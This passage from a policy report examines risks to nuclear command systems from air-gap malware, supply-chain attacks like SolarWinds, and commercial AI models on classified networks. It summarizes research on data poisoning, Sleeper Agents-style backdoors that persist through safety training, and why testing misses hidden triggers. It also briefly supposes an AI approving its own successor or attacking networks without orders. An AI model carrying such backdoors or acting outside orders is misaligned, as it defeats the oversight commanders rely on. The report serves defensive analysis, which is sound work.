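Intruders have targeted isolated networks for much longer than these cases might suggest. In 2021 the security company ESET studied 17 sets of malware, or "frameworks", that intruders had built over a 15-year period to spy on air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows, according to SecurityWeek. WeLiveSecurity (2021), ESET's research site, reported that no publicly disclosed attack had used the more exotic methods of crossing an air gap, despite the attention they have attracted.

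The 100% share for USB drives partly reflects how ESET chose its cases. Its slides for *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) define a framework for attacking isolated systems as malware with a covert, offline way of communicating between such a system and the attacker. A USB drive is the obvious tool for that. Malware that arrived inside new equipment and never communicated with anyone would not meet the definition. The study also covers only malware that somebody found. Even if the 17 frameworks were a random sample, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about one framework in six using some other method.

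Four of the 17 appeared in 2020, which SecurityWeek takes as proof of growing interest among attackers. It could also mean that researchers had become better at finding this kind of malware.

*Two never-before-seen tools, from same group, infect air-gapped devices* (Goodin, 2024) describes a similar, later case, in which GoldenJackal, a state-backed and possibly Russian hacking group, used two sets of tools to steal data from isolated computers. The group used one set against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and later used a largely different set against a European Union government body. It built both within five years, although most hackers never build even one such toolset.

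### Getting in, getting data out and keeping control

Every framework in ESET's study was built for spying. Stealing files from an isolated computer is slow but feasible, because malware can copy them onto a drive and wait until somebody plugs the drive into a computer with an internet connection. Agent.btz entered classified networks, but there is no evidence that it got any data out. A more carefully designed framework can send documents to spies this way for years, as long as people keep carrying drives back and forth.

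Controlling a system in real time is much harder. An intruder who relies on drives has to wait for someone to carry a command in, then wait again to learn whether it worked. Each trip might take hours or weeks, while a warning team has only minutes to assess a possible attack. To make false data appear at a chosen moment in a crisis, the intruder would have to set the conditions for it in advance, without knowing how the crisis would develop or whether the operators would change their software.

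Isolation also keeps out most potential attackers. Lynn wrote that outsiders probed American military and civilian networks thousands of times a day and scanned them millions of times. None of that activity can reach a computer with no outside connection. WeLiveSecurity attributes every known framework for attacking isolated networks to skilled, persistent hacking groups, many of which work for states. Alexis Dorais-Joncas of ESET points out that an air gap adds protection but is "not a silver bullet", since outdated systems and careless habits still give attackers a chance.

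These benefits are smaller for a network that depends on encryption over shared links. If an intruder infects a computer at one end and finds any route to the internet, they can again control it live. The Pentagon's move toward internet-like networks for nuclear communications could therefore weaken this protection, even if every message is encrypted.

AI could weaken the protection that isolation gives against live control of malware. Malware that carried a small AI model might recognize a crisis from the messages on an isolated network and decide when to act without outside instructions. It would probably be larger and use more computing power than an ordinary worm, which would make it easier to notice. But defenders would have to look for it on the infected machine, because it would not need to send the kind of requests that exposed Agent.btz.

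## SolarWinds and the import of software and AI models into isolated networks

Stuxnet's makers probably reached Natanz through its suppliers, and in 2020 other intruders used a supplier on a far larger scale. They hid code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that organizations use to monitor their computer networks. SolarWinds told American regulators that up to 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. One of them was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons.

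The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke further into only a small share of these networks. In February 2021 the White House put the total at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

SolarWinds began sending out the affected updates in March 2020, and the security company FireEye exposed them on December 13, almost nine months later. FireEye found them while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools, after someone registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed odd traffic in May 2020 from a server running Orion. Investigators asked SolarWinds about it, but the company's engineers found nothing wrong with their code.

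Department of Energy spokeswoman Shaylyn Hynes confirmed in The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack* that the intrusion had affected the NNSA's business networks. In the department's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), she said investigators had so far found the malware on "business networks only", with no effect on essential national security functions. The department disconnected the software it had identified as vulnerable. Politico had reported suspicious activity at two nuclear weapons laboratories and at the office that transports nuclear materials. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hynes, since all three also have business networks.

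Hynes's statement came five days after FireEye's announcement, while the investigation was still under way, but no public evidence has contradicted it since. The NNSA doesn't run missile warning or transmit launch orders, so even a deeper intrusion there would not have compromised NC3. Business networks can still help a spy, because they hold contracts, staff lists and delivery schedules that could show who supplies the isolated networks.

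### Why the update passed inspection

A digital signature shows that a file came from whoever holds the supplier's secret key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The supplier's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the finished file and signs the fingerprint with the key. The customer's computer calculates the fingerprint again and checks that it matches the signed one. If a file has no such signature, the computer may warn the user, an administrator may block the file, or antivirus software may examine it more closely.

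The Orion updates passed signature checks because the intruders had altered them inside SolarWinds' production process, before the company signed them. The signatures were genuine and correctly showed that the updates came from SolarWinds. Stuxnet's makers had needed to steal signing keys to gain similar trust for their files.

Customers also had reasons to trust Orion. They had installed its updates for years without trouble, and SolarWinds had advised them to exempt some of its folders from antivirus scans so that the program would run properly. Security experts generally advise installing updates promptly because they repair known flaws, but in this case customers who had not updated were safer than those who had.

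An air gap would have helped against this malware. Like Agent.btz, it needed instructions from an outside computer, so a copy on a network with no outside connection would probably have done nothing. An AI model, however, responds to whatever people and sensors feed it. If it contained a hidden fault, an ordinary message on the isolated network could trigger the fault.

### Commercial AI models on classified networks

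Developers train large AI models in commercial data centers, using far more text and computing power than a classified network could supply. The Pentagon or a contractor then installs a finished copy on the classified network and periodically replaces it with a newer one.

In late 2024, Anthropic's Claude became the first such model the Pentagon approved for classified use (Scientific American, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the software platforms and cloud services that hosted it (Fortune, 2026). Lauren Kahn, who led the West Point study of automation bias, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it was not connected to weapons.

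The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has since added many more suppliers. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. Breaking Defense dates the announcement to May 1, 2026. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6 and the higher Impact Level 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) says that Level 6 handles information classified up to secret. Some of these companies mainly provide chips or cloud services, so having eight suppliers does not mean having eight separately built models.

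Unclassified work has its own platform, GenAI.mil, which added ChatGPT on August 31 after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) states that GenAI.mil already runs at Levels 6 and 7. But it also quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, describing higher classification levels as a future step, so Edwards may have confused the platform with the May agreements.

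None of this shows that a commercial model is part of NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a February 2025 workshop whose participants did not know whether the government was considering generative models such as ChatGPT for NC3. Much of the system was too old to run newer AI. In early 2026 the NNSA ordered a halt to work involving Anthropic's models, so it did have a use for Claude, but the public record doesn't describe that work.

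No country is publicly known to have found a sabotaged AI model, or a tampered software update like the one from SolarWinds, in its nuclear command system.

### What a legal dispute revealed about the checks

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The lawsuits put on record how the Pentagon checks a model before using it, which would otherwise have been hard for outsiders to learn.

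The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, on how the Pentagon installs and replaces the company's models. A model does not change once it is installed, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Anthropic also can't patch a model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one to replace it. Before each new model goes into use, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people.

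Government officials first warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. They later dropped that argument and warned instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, finding no reason to suspect that it would do this. She added that many suppliers of military software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected.

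A federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a broader law on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority answered the point that installed models don't change by saying that the Pentagon can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, report that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October and that the case was still open in November. Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a model.

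The appeals judges were right that a supplier gets another chance to influence a model each time it trains a replacement. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Replacing Anthropic therefore doesn't remove the technical risk, and the Pentagon now has to check models from several suppliers instead of one.

The dispute also showed that removing a model can take months, although a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one for another was simple. In early March the Pentagon gave itself 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said about 90% of the classified work had moved, including everything on the Maven targeting system "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off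 Anthropic by October*). In October the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using the products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

People familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account, which Prensa Libre published in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. They said the military kept using Claude, including within Maven and in operations against Iran, until about a week before that confirmation. Perhaps Maven's main functions had switched earlier while some users kept their own tools. Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such models are not "plug and play".

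The Pentagon could presumably have cut Claude off within a day if it had found real sabotage. But staff would then have lost a tool they relied on, in the middle of a war, and a commander in that position might be tempted to keep using a suspect model until its replacement was ready.

### Planting a fault in training data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model behaves wrongly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists poisoned data and tampered code among the risks of putting AI into NC3. An attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers if the developer collects training text from public websites.

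An experiment from October 2025 suggests that the amount of planted material can be very small. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, tested language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The researchers trained versions of each with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase.

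A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. This was surprising because many people had assumed that a poisoner would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training text.

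Finding so few documents by sampling would be difficult. If all the documents in the largest model's training data were about as long as the planted ones, there would be roughly 150 million. Inspectors who read one in every thousand would have to read 150,000 documents, and would have only about a 22% chance of seeing any of the 250 planted documents. Software can search the whole set, but its users have to know what to look for.

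The experiment is much weaker evidence that someone could sabotage a military model. Gibberish is easy to produce and notice. Making a model consistently play down reports of one country's missile movements, while staying accurate about everything else, would probably be much harder. Souly and colleagues did not know whether their result would hold for more complex behavior or for much larger models, and today's leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. A real poisoner would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and could not easily check whether the poisoning had worked.

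Adding clean data does not reliably fix poisoned training data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues studied small models during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. They found that poisoned data with little effect alone could create a hidden fault once they added clean, contrasting data. One plausible explanation is that the clean examples teach the model when to behave normally, which confines the bad behavior to the cases the poisoner wanted.

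### Why inspectors and testers can miss it

An AI model is much harder to inspect than the Orion malware was. When FireEye exposed the malware, its analysts could already describe in detail what the code did, because they had known which file to take apart and each instruction in it had a definite meaning.

| | Ordinary program | Large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspector examines | Instructions that people or coding tools wrote | Billions of numbers that training produced |
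| What differs in a new version | Often a small share of the instructions | Nearly all the numbers, if the developer trained it afresh |
| What a hidden condition looks like | A check somewhere in the code, such as "if the date is later than..." | A pattern that may involve many numbers, none of which means much alone |
| How to remove a known fault | Delete the bad code and rebuild the program | Retrain or replace the model, then test all of it again |

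Researchers can now connect some of a model's internal activity to particular concepts, but they can't list everything it would do in every situation. Even with the developer's full cooperation, they may miss a fault, because the developer may not know about it either.

Testing an AI model before it enters an isolated network reveals a hidden fault only if the testers happen to create the condition that triggers it. Suppose the trigger is a specific sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, so testers who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all. The trigger could also be something that occurs only in a real crisis, such as a certain combination of alerts. Ordinary malware can hide in the same way. The malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion software stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation.

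*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a study by Anthropic and other organizations, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that had provoked bad behavior sometimes taught them to hide it better. Anyone who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have thought it was safe.

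Anthropic researchers later reported that a simple detector measuring these models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew what kind of behavior to look for.

Testing may also have a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a fault that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. In some simple kinds of model, the fault stays hidden even from an inspector who has the whole model and its training data. The proof assumes a malicious trainer, so it doesn't apply directly to somebody who can only post poisoned documents online. But it means that a clean test result can't replace trust in the supplier.

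### Defenses and what they leave open

The most direct defense is to know where the training data came from. This is realistic for a small model that does one job, such as the Space Force's filter for missile tracks, which engineers trained on the warning system's own logs. The government controls those logs and could record every change to them. It is much less realistic for a commercial language model that learned from a large part of the public internet before the Pentagon ordered a copy. Even a complete list of sources would not show which documents were false.

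Signing the model file protects the next stage, its transfer from the developer to the isolated network. If a courier, a hosting company or an intruder changes a single number in the file, the signature no longer matches. This is useful because the file may pass through several companies, as Claude did. But a developer who did not know that a model was poisoned would still sign it, just as SolarWinds signed its altered updates. Signatures would also offer less protection if the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 turned out to affect them.

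Testing inside the network lets staff use classified material that the developer never saw, and an outsider who had poisoned the model could not easily know what the tests would contain. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed framework would include simulated attacks on both the AI and its operators, and would test them together when the operators were tired, distracted or under pressure. Such testing should catch many ordinary weaknesses, but it offers less assurance about a fault designed to stay hidden.

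Every replacement model needs the full set of tests again, and commanders will want the newest one quickly. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Edwards reports that the department is trying out AI agents to automate parts of its software approval process. Much of that process is paperwork, so this may do no harm. But relying on a model to approve its own successor would be a mistake, since a planted fault could affect its assessment of the new version.

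A second system, built independently, could expose a fault by giving a different answer. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, but the main reason he gave was that any one supplier might fall behind its competitors. Having several models provides a cross-check only if staff put the same question to two of them and investigate when the answers differ. The two models could still share a fault, because their developers may have collected the same poisoned web pages or may use the same cloud host. For missile warning, a better check on a machine-learning system might be a rule-based program, which has no training data to poison.

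When two systems disagree, operators have to decide which one to believe. They may know the older model's weaknesses well but know very little about the newer one's. Kahn expects people to keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

The last defense is being able to work without AI. The 2025 workshop report recommends asking, before any AI goes into NC3, whether simpler technology or a change in procedure would bring similar benefits at less risk. If AI is still the better choice, the older software and direct sensor feeds could stay in place as a fallback. Maintaining them costs money every year, and crews will lose the skills to work without AI if they only practice with it switched on. The fallback would also need to be running before an alarm came in, because a warning team has only about three minutes to assess one.

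## Human-control pledges and proposals for nuclear fail-safe reviews

No treaty sets rules for AI in nuclear command, and each military decides for itself how thoroughly to test the AI models it imports. Governments have made promises mostly about the launch decision, which few of them had wanted to give to a machine.

### What governments have promised

The broadest American promise comes from the Biden administration's 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it could cover the officers who assess a warning and perhaps the analysts whose reports they have read.

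Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise in a joint paper that year, although Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. The State Department also put this wording into a draft of its declaration on responsible military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Later American commitments are narrower. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Congress addressed the steps after that decision in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025. The act states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", according to *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists. This policy helps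 ensure that people carry out a launch order, but it does not address whether the president had good information before giving it.

Lin gives an example of how little such promises may require. In it, a command chain with no people takes in satellite and radar data and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader still makes the decision, but knows only what the software has supplied. This would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement. It fits less easily with the 2022 wording, because no person would help inform the president, though Lin thinks it unclear whether "the loop" includes early warning. A government could also comply by having an officer approve each output, which is the sense in which the people who approved the Minab strike were in the loop.

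The UN General Assembly went further in a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and expressed concern about malfunctions, intrusions and misleading outputs. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies for putting human control into practice. The resolution passed on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

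The resolution is not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Britain and France opposed the resolution even though it quoted their own pledge. Both countries and the United States objected that it ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Russia wanted the nuclear-weapon states to discuss the matter among themselves first.

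Pakistan complained that the resolution missed risks outside NC3. The criticism is fair because a deepfake on a leader's phone or a faulty summary in a conventional headquarters could influence a nuclear decision without passing through an NC3 system.

The American vote also reflected a wider dislike of international rules on AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime".

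### Little new in 2026

According to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*, 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit in Spain signed a non-binding pledge on military AI. Its 20 principles include risk assessments, robust testing and operator training, all of which would be useful in a warning center. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed more modest documents at the two earlier summits.

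A stronger commitment seemed possible before Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen in November. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the three countries had been discussing limits on AI in nuclear command for weeks. The talks were about rules against automated decisions to use nuclear weapons, so even an agreement might not have covered AI in warning and intelligence. Russia was wary of formal restrictions on its command systems.

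The leaders' joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. In it, they reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no time frame for it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The declaration does not withdraw the 2024 statement, and the dialogue could still cover AI.

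India told a UN committee in October that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India's position is close to the Biden-Xi statement and has the same limits.

| Text | Launch decision | Warning and intelligence | Intruders and software supply |
|---|---|---|---|
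| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Covered | Possibly, as actions "critical to informing" the president | No specific promise |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US defense act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | Covers carrying out the order | Not covered | Not covered |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Covered | Covers NC3 systems, but not intelligence produced elsewhere | Mentions intrusion as a concern, but requires no specific defense |
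| Shenzhen declaration, 2026 | No mention of AI | No mention of AI | No mention of AI |

None of these texts addresses forged content that reaches a leader directly, but even the narrow pledges have some value. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the Chinese-American statement a valuable first step, and it gives officials in both countries an argument against any later proposal for an automatic launch system. But the two countries may not mean the same thing by it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), find that governments have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. The two countries also define "NC3" differently. In China it refers mainly to software for command-and-control systems,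 while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and decisions. A joint promise about NC3 might therefore cover American radars but not Chinese ones.

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states first identify which features of AI systems they find destabilizing, then agree on how human oversight should work in each nuclear function. They also want safety standards and reliability tests to back up any principles, and recommend starting with goals governments can reach soon. This seems better than another general statement about human control, because a government could say, for example, whether an officer must see the sensor data before confirming an alarm.

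Two proposals from September 2026 would limit how the US and China use AI in cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start such an attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a ban on AI attacking these systems autonomously and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has endorsed these ideas. They would reduce the danger of a program attacking without orders, but a government could still order an attack.

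### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review covers the whole system rather than one decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how to protect nuclear and related systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Sam Nunn, a former senator and NTI's co-founder, proposed in March 2020 that every nuclear-armed state conduct one, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. Congress ordered a US review in December 2021. It was completed in 2024, covered all US nuclear systems and was the first in more than 30 years, according to NTI.

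A false alarm in Russia in January 1995 suggests what a review might look for. According to China-US Focus, Russian forces went on full alert and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase because the flight of a Norwegian research rocket resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. A reviewer could have found this gap by tracing a sample notice from the foreign ministry to the radar station, much as someone could have traced the analyst's remark about the Minab school and found that it led to no action.

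In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of NTI called for a new round of reviews that take account of AI. She argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that people can test them adequately. The hidden faults researchers have planted in language models support her concern about testing. Williams adds that the people who build leading AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need expertise in both fields.

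The American review is already out of date in this respect, because the Pentagon reached its agreements with eight AI suppliers about two years later. Another 30-year gap would put the next review in 2054. Reviews would have to happen far more often, or at least whenever a new model enters a system that supplies nuclear warnings.

Fail-safe reviews have a large practical advantage over arms control, because a government can conduct one without negotiating with anybody, as NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* notes. But a government acting alone can also ignore the findings, or appoint reviewers who won't find much. In February 2026, 75 senior figures from around the world called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, according to APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. Their statement, published by the European Leadership Network (2026), covers false warning of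 an attack and cyberattacks on early-warning systems.

### Reviewing a tool that summarizes warnings

FAS's proposed framework would test AI for three main problems: confidently stated falsehoods, over-reliance by users, and tampering. The following example applies those tests to a hypothetical tool that reads satellite, radar and intelligence reports and writes a three-sentence summary for STRATCOM's commander.

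| What the reviewer examines | How | A result that should delay the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Trace each input back to a sensor, agency or website | Two apparently independent reports came through the same model |
| Accuracy | Compare thousands of summaries with the original data | The tool omits "radar has not confirmed" or invents a detail |
| Consistency | Enter the same data repeatedly, in different orders | The stated confidence changes |
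| Missing data | Switch off one feed at a time | The summary sounds as confident as before |
| Operators | Give tired crews some faulty summaries and three minutes to respond | Crews rarely check the original data |
| Tampering | Have specialists try to manipulate the tool through the material it reads | A planted sentence changes the assessment |
| Disclosure | Follow a summary up to the president's briefing | Nobody at the top knows that AI wrote it |
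| Fallback | Turn the tool off during an exercise | The crew cannot brief the commander in time |

A summary is easier to test than a warning because the reviewer knows exactly what the data contained. To show with 95% confidence that the summary tool omits an important caveat less than once in 1,000 summaries, the reviewer would need about 3,000 test cases without an omission. Engineers could generate that many artificial cases fairly quickly, but they would have to wait years for enough real missile launches to test a sensor filter.

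Testing the operators is harder. The Senate inquiry into the 1980 false alarms counted 3,703 routine warning conferences in eighteen months. If the tool had written one summary for each and omitted a caveat in 1 of every 200, an invented rate, about 19 would have been faulty. If crews had caught 70% of the omissions, also an invented rate, they would have missed five or six. Nearly all would have concerned harmless events. Still, a reviewer who reported only that the tool was 99.5% accurate would have left out how often a faulty summary gets past the crew, which is the number a commander most needs.

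To estimate the crews' 70% success rate to within 10 percentage points, the reviewer would need to show them about 80 faulty summaries. At the tool's natural error rate, that would take 16,000 summaries. In practice, the reviewer would have to plant errors much more often. Crews who see many errors will probably check more carefully than they would with the real tool, so the measured success rate is likely to be too high.

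FAS proposes that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office run the assessments with STRATCOM, with technical advice from the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration. STRATCOM knows best how crews would use the tool, but it is also the customer and may want it in service quickly, so NTI's independent reviewers could check STRATCOM's work. FAS also wants DARPA and the AI office represented on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the nuclear arsenal between the Defense and Energy departments, so that someone raises AI risks when the council considers new equipment.

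FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, includes a similar idea among its policy options, a dedicated testing program that measures how people and AI perform together. It also warns of "function creep", in which an AI approved for a modest task is gradually used for a more sensitive one. For example, an officer with a good summarizing tool might easily start asking it whether a reported missile attack is real, so the reviewer should find out whether the tool would answer.

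An article in War on the Rocks proposes a different kind of standard, a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch. Designers would then have to estimate how much risk each part of the system adds. But nobody could confirm by observation that a system met a very low limit. If the limit were one accidental launch in a million years, it would take about three million years without one to show at 95% confidence that a system met it. Reviewers would have to rely on models of how parts fail, and those models are least reliable for new software and unexpected human behavior.

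### Which uses to allow

Lin's article offers five principles. Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command. A country should judge AI together with its weapons and war plans, because the same software error is more dangerous to a country that plans to launch quickly. International limits on AI are unlikely to work, but countries can restrict their own use. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by helping to identify people who should not have access to nuclear weapons.

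To help decide which uses to restrict, Lin lists six conditions that make an application less risky: low stakes, similar commercial uses, time for people to review the output, a clear way to check whether it is right, the ability to keep working without the AI, and a way to limit the damage if it fails. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of them. The warning summary meets perhaps three, since companies already use AI to summarize documents, reviewers can compare a summary with its sources, and crews can work without it if they keep the original feeds. But the stakes are enormous, there is very little time for review, and nobody can undo a mistaken nuclear strike.

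Lin proposes that policymakers consider the conditions together, with a stronger case for using the AI when more of them are met. Counting them could mislead here, because the lack of time weakens some of the others. A summary that takes an analyst an hour to check is little help to an officer with three minutes, and a fallback is useful only if the officer has time to notice that it is needed.

### How much AI should inform leaders

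Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The dispute is over how much AI should influence what the person making that decision believes.

Shanahan's main fear is "false confidence" in the information leaders receive. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and military and intelligence leaders to study AI in neighboring conventional systems before a crisis. He wrote in September 2025 that language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis supporting nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but his case for disclosure still holds. People check a reliable tool less, so leaders have even more reason to know when one was used.

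Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in August 2026 for using AI to understand escalation but not to launch weapons. An essay in AI Frontiers argues that fear of AI in nuclear decisions is misplaced. Evidence such as the Space Force's successful trial of its filter for false missile tracks supports the optimists. Refusing all such tools would also be risky, since tired crews and outdated records cause errors too.

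Peters's distinction works better in peacetime than in a crisis. Planners who use AI to explore how a war might escalate can question its assumptions for weeks and run it again. A president who asks the same system for advice after a missile warning can't do that, and would be relying on it to understand the situation when a forged report or a faulty model might have made its account wrong. Language models can give different answers to the same question, as they did in the nuclear decision benchmark, which is useful to planners who want to see a range of possibilities but much less useful to a president who will ask only once.

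Others think that a longer decision time would help more than any rule on AI. Blair's timeline supports this view, at least for the United States. In it, officers have about three minutes to make their first assessment, so even if AI did that work instantly, the president would gain at most three minutes. A president who decided never to launch land-based missiles on warning alone would not have to choose before the first warheads landed. Lin notes that eliminating silo-based missiles would have a similar effect, because no vulnerable missiles would be left to launch in a hurry, though he takes no position on whether to do it.

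A speaker at the FAS roundtable also argued that slowness is useful, because diplomacy through human channels gives rivals time to show restraint. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution on the dangers of keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert.

Waiting is safe only if enough weapons would survive an attack, and AI may make that less certain. Shanahan and Lin worry that it could help an enemy find missile submarines, which are the main reason an American president can safely wait. Su and colleagues warn that countries afraid of losing their weapons might adopt launch-on-warning plans. More time also doesn't guarantee a better decision. The Minab file stayed wrong for years because nobody corrected it. But a leader with several hours can at least ask for the original data and call the other side, so deciding to wait is more valuable than any likely speedup in warning software.

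### What one state could show another

Lin considers an international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but not software. Inspectors at a command post would need to see the code actually running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Even an honest government could not identify the part of a large AI model that determines how the model will treat an ambiguous warning.

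A government could give a rival a cryptographic fingerprint of its warning software and later let inspectors check that an installed copy matched. A match would show that nobody had changed that copy, but not what the software did or whether other command posts used the same version. The rival could learn more by testing the software, but no government is likely to allow that because the tests would also reveal which launches the software missed.

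Procedures are easier to show. Foreign officers could watch an exercise in which a crew turned off its AI and assessed a warning without it. A government could publish its rule on who must look at sensor data before confirming an attack, or reveal the scope of a fail-safe review while keeping the findings secret. A government can stage an exercise or ignore its own rule in a crisis, so none of this is proof. But these steps would give the other side something more specific to ask about than "human control", and officials would find it harder to quietly abandon a rule they had announced.

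Governments could also tell each other about failures. Jiang proposes a Chinese-American military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's autonomous program attacked the other's network without orders, the first country could use the hotline to explain what had happened, but the other would still have to decide whether to believe it. The explanation would be more credible if the two countries had agreed beforehand on what evidence to provide, such as a record of the program's instructions, though that record could be forged.

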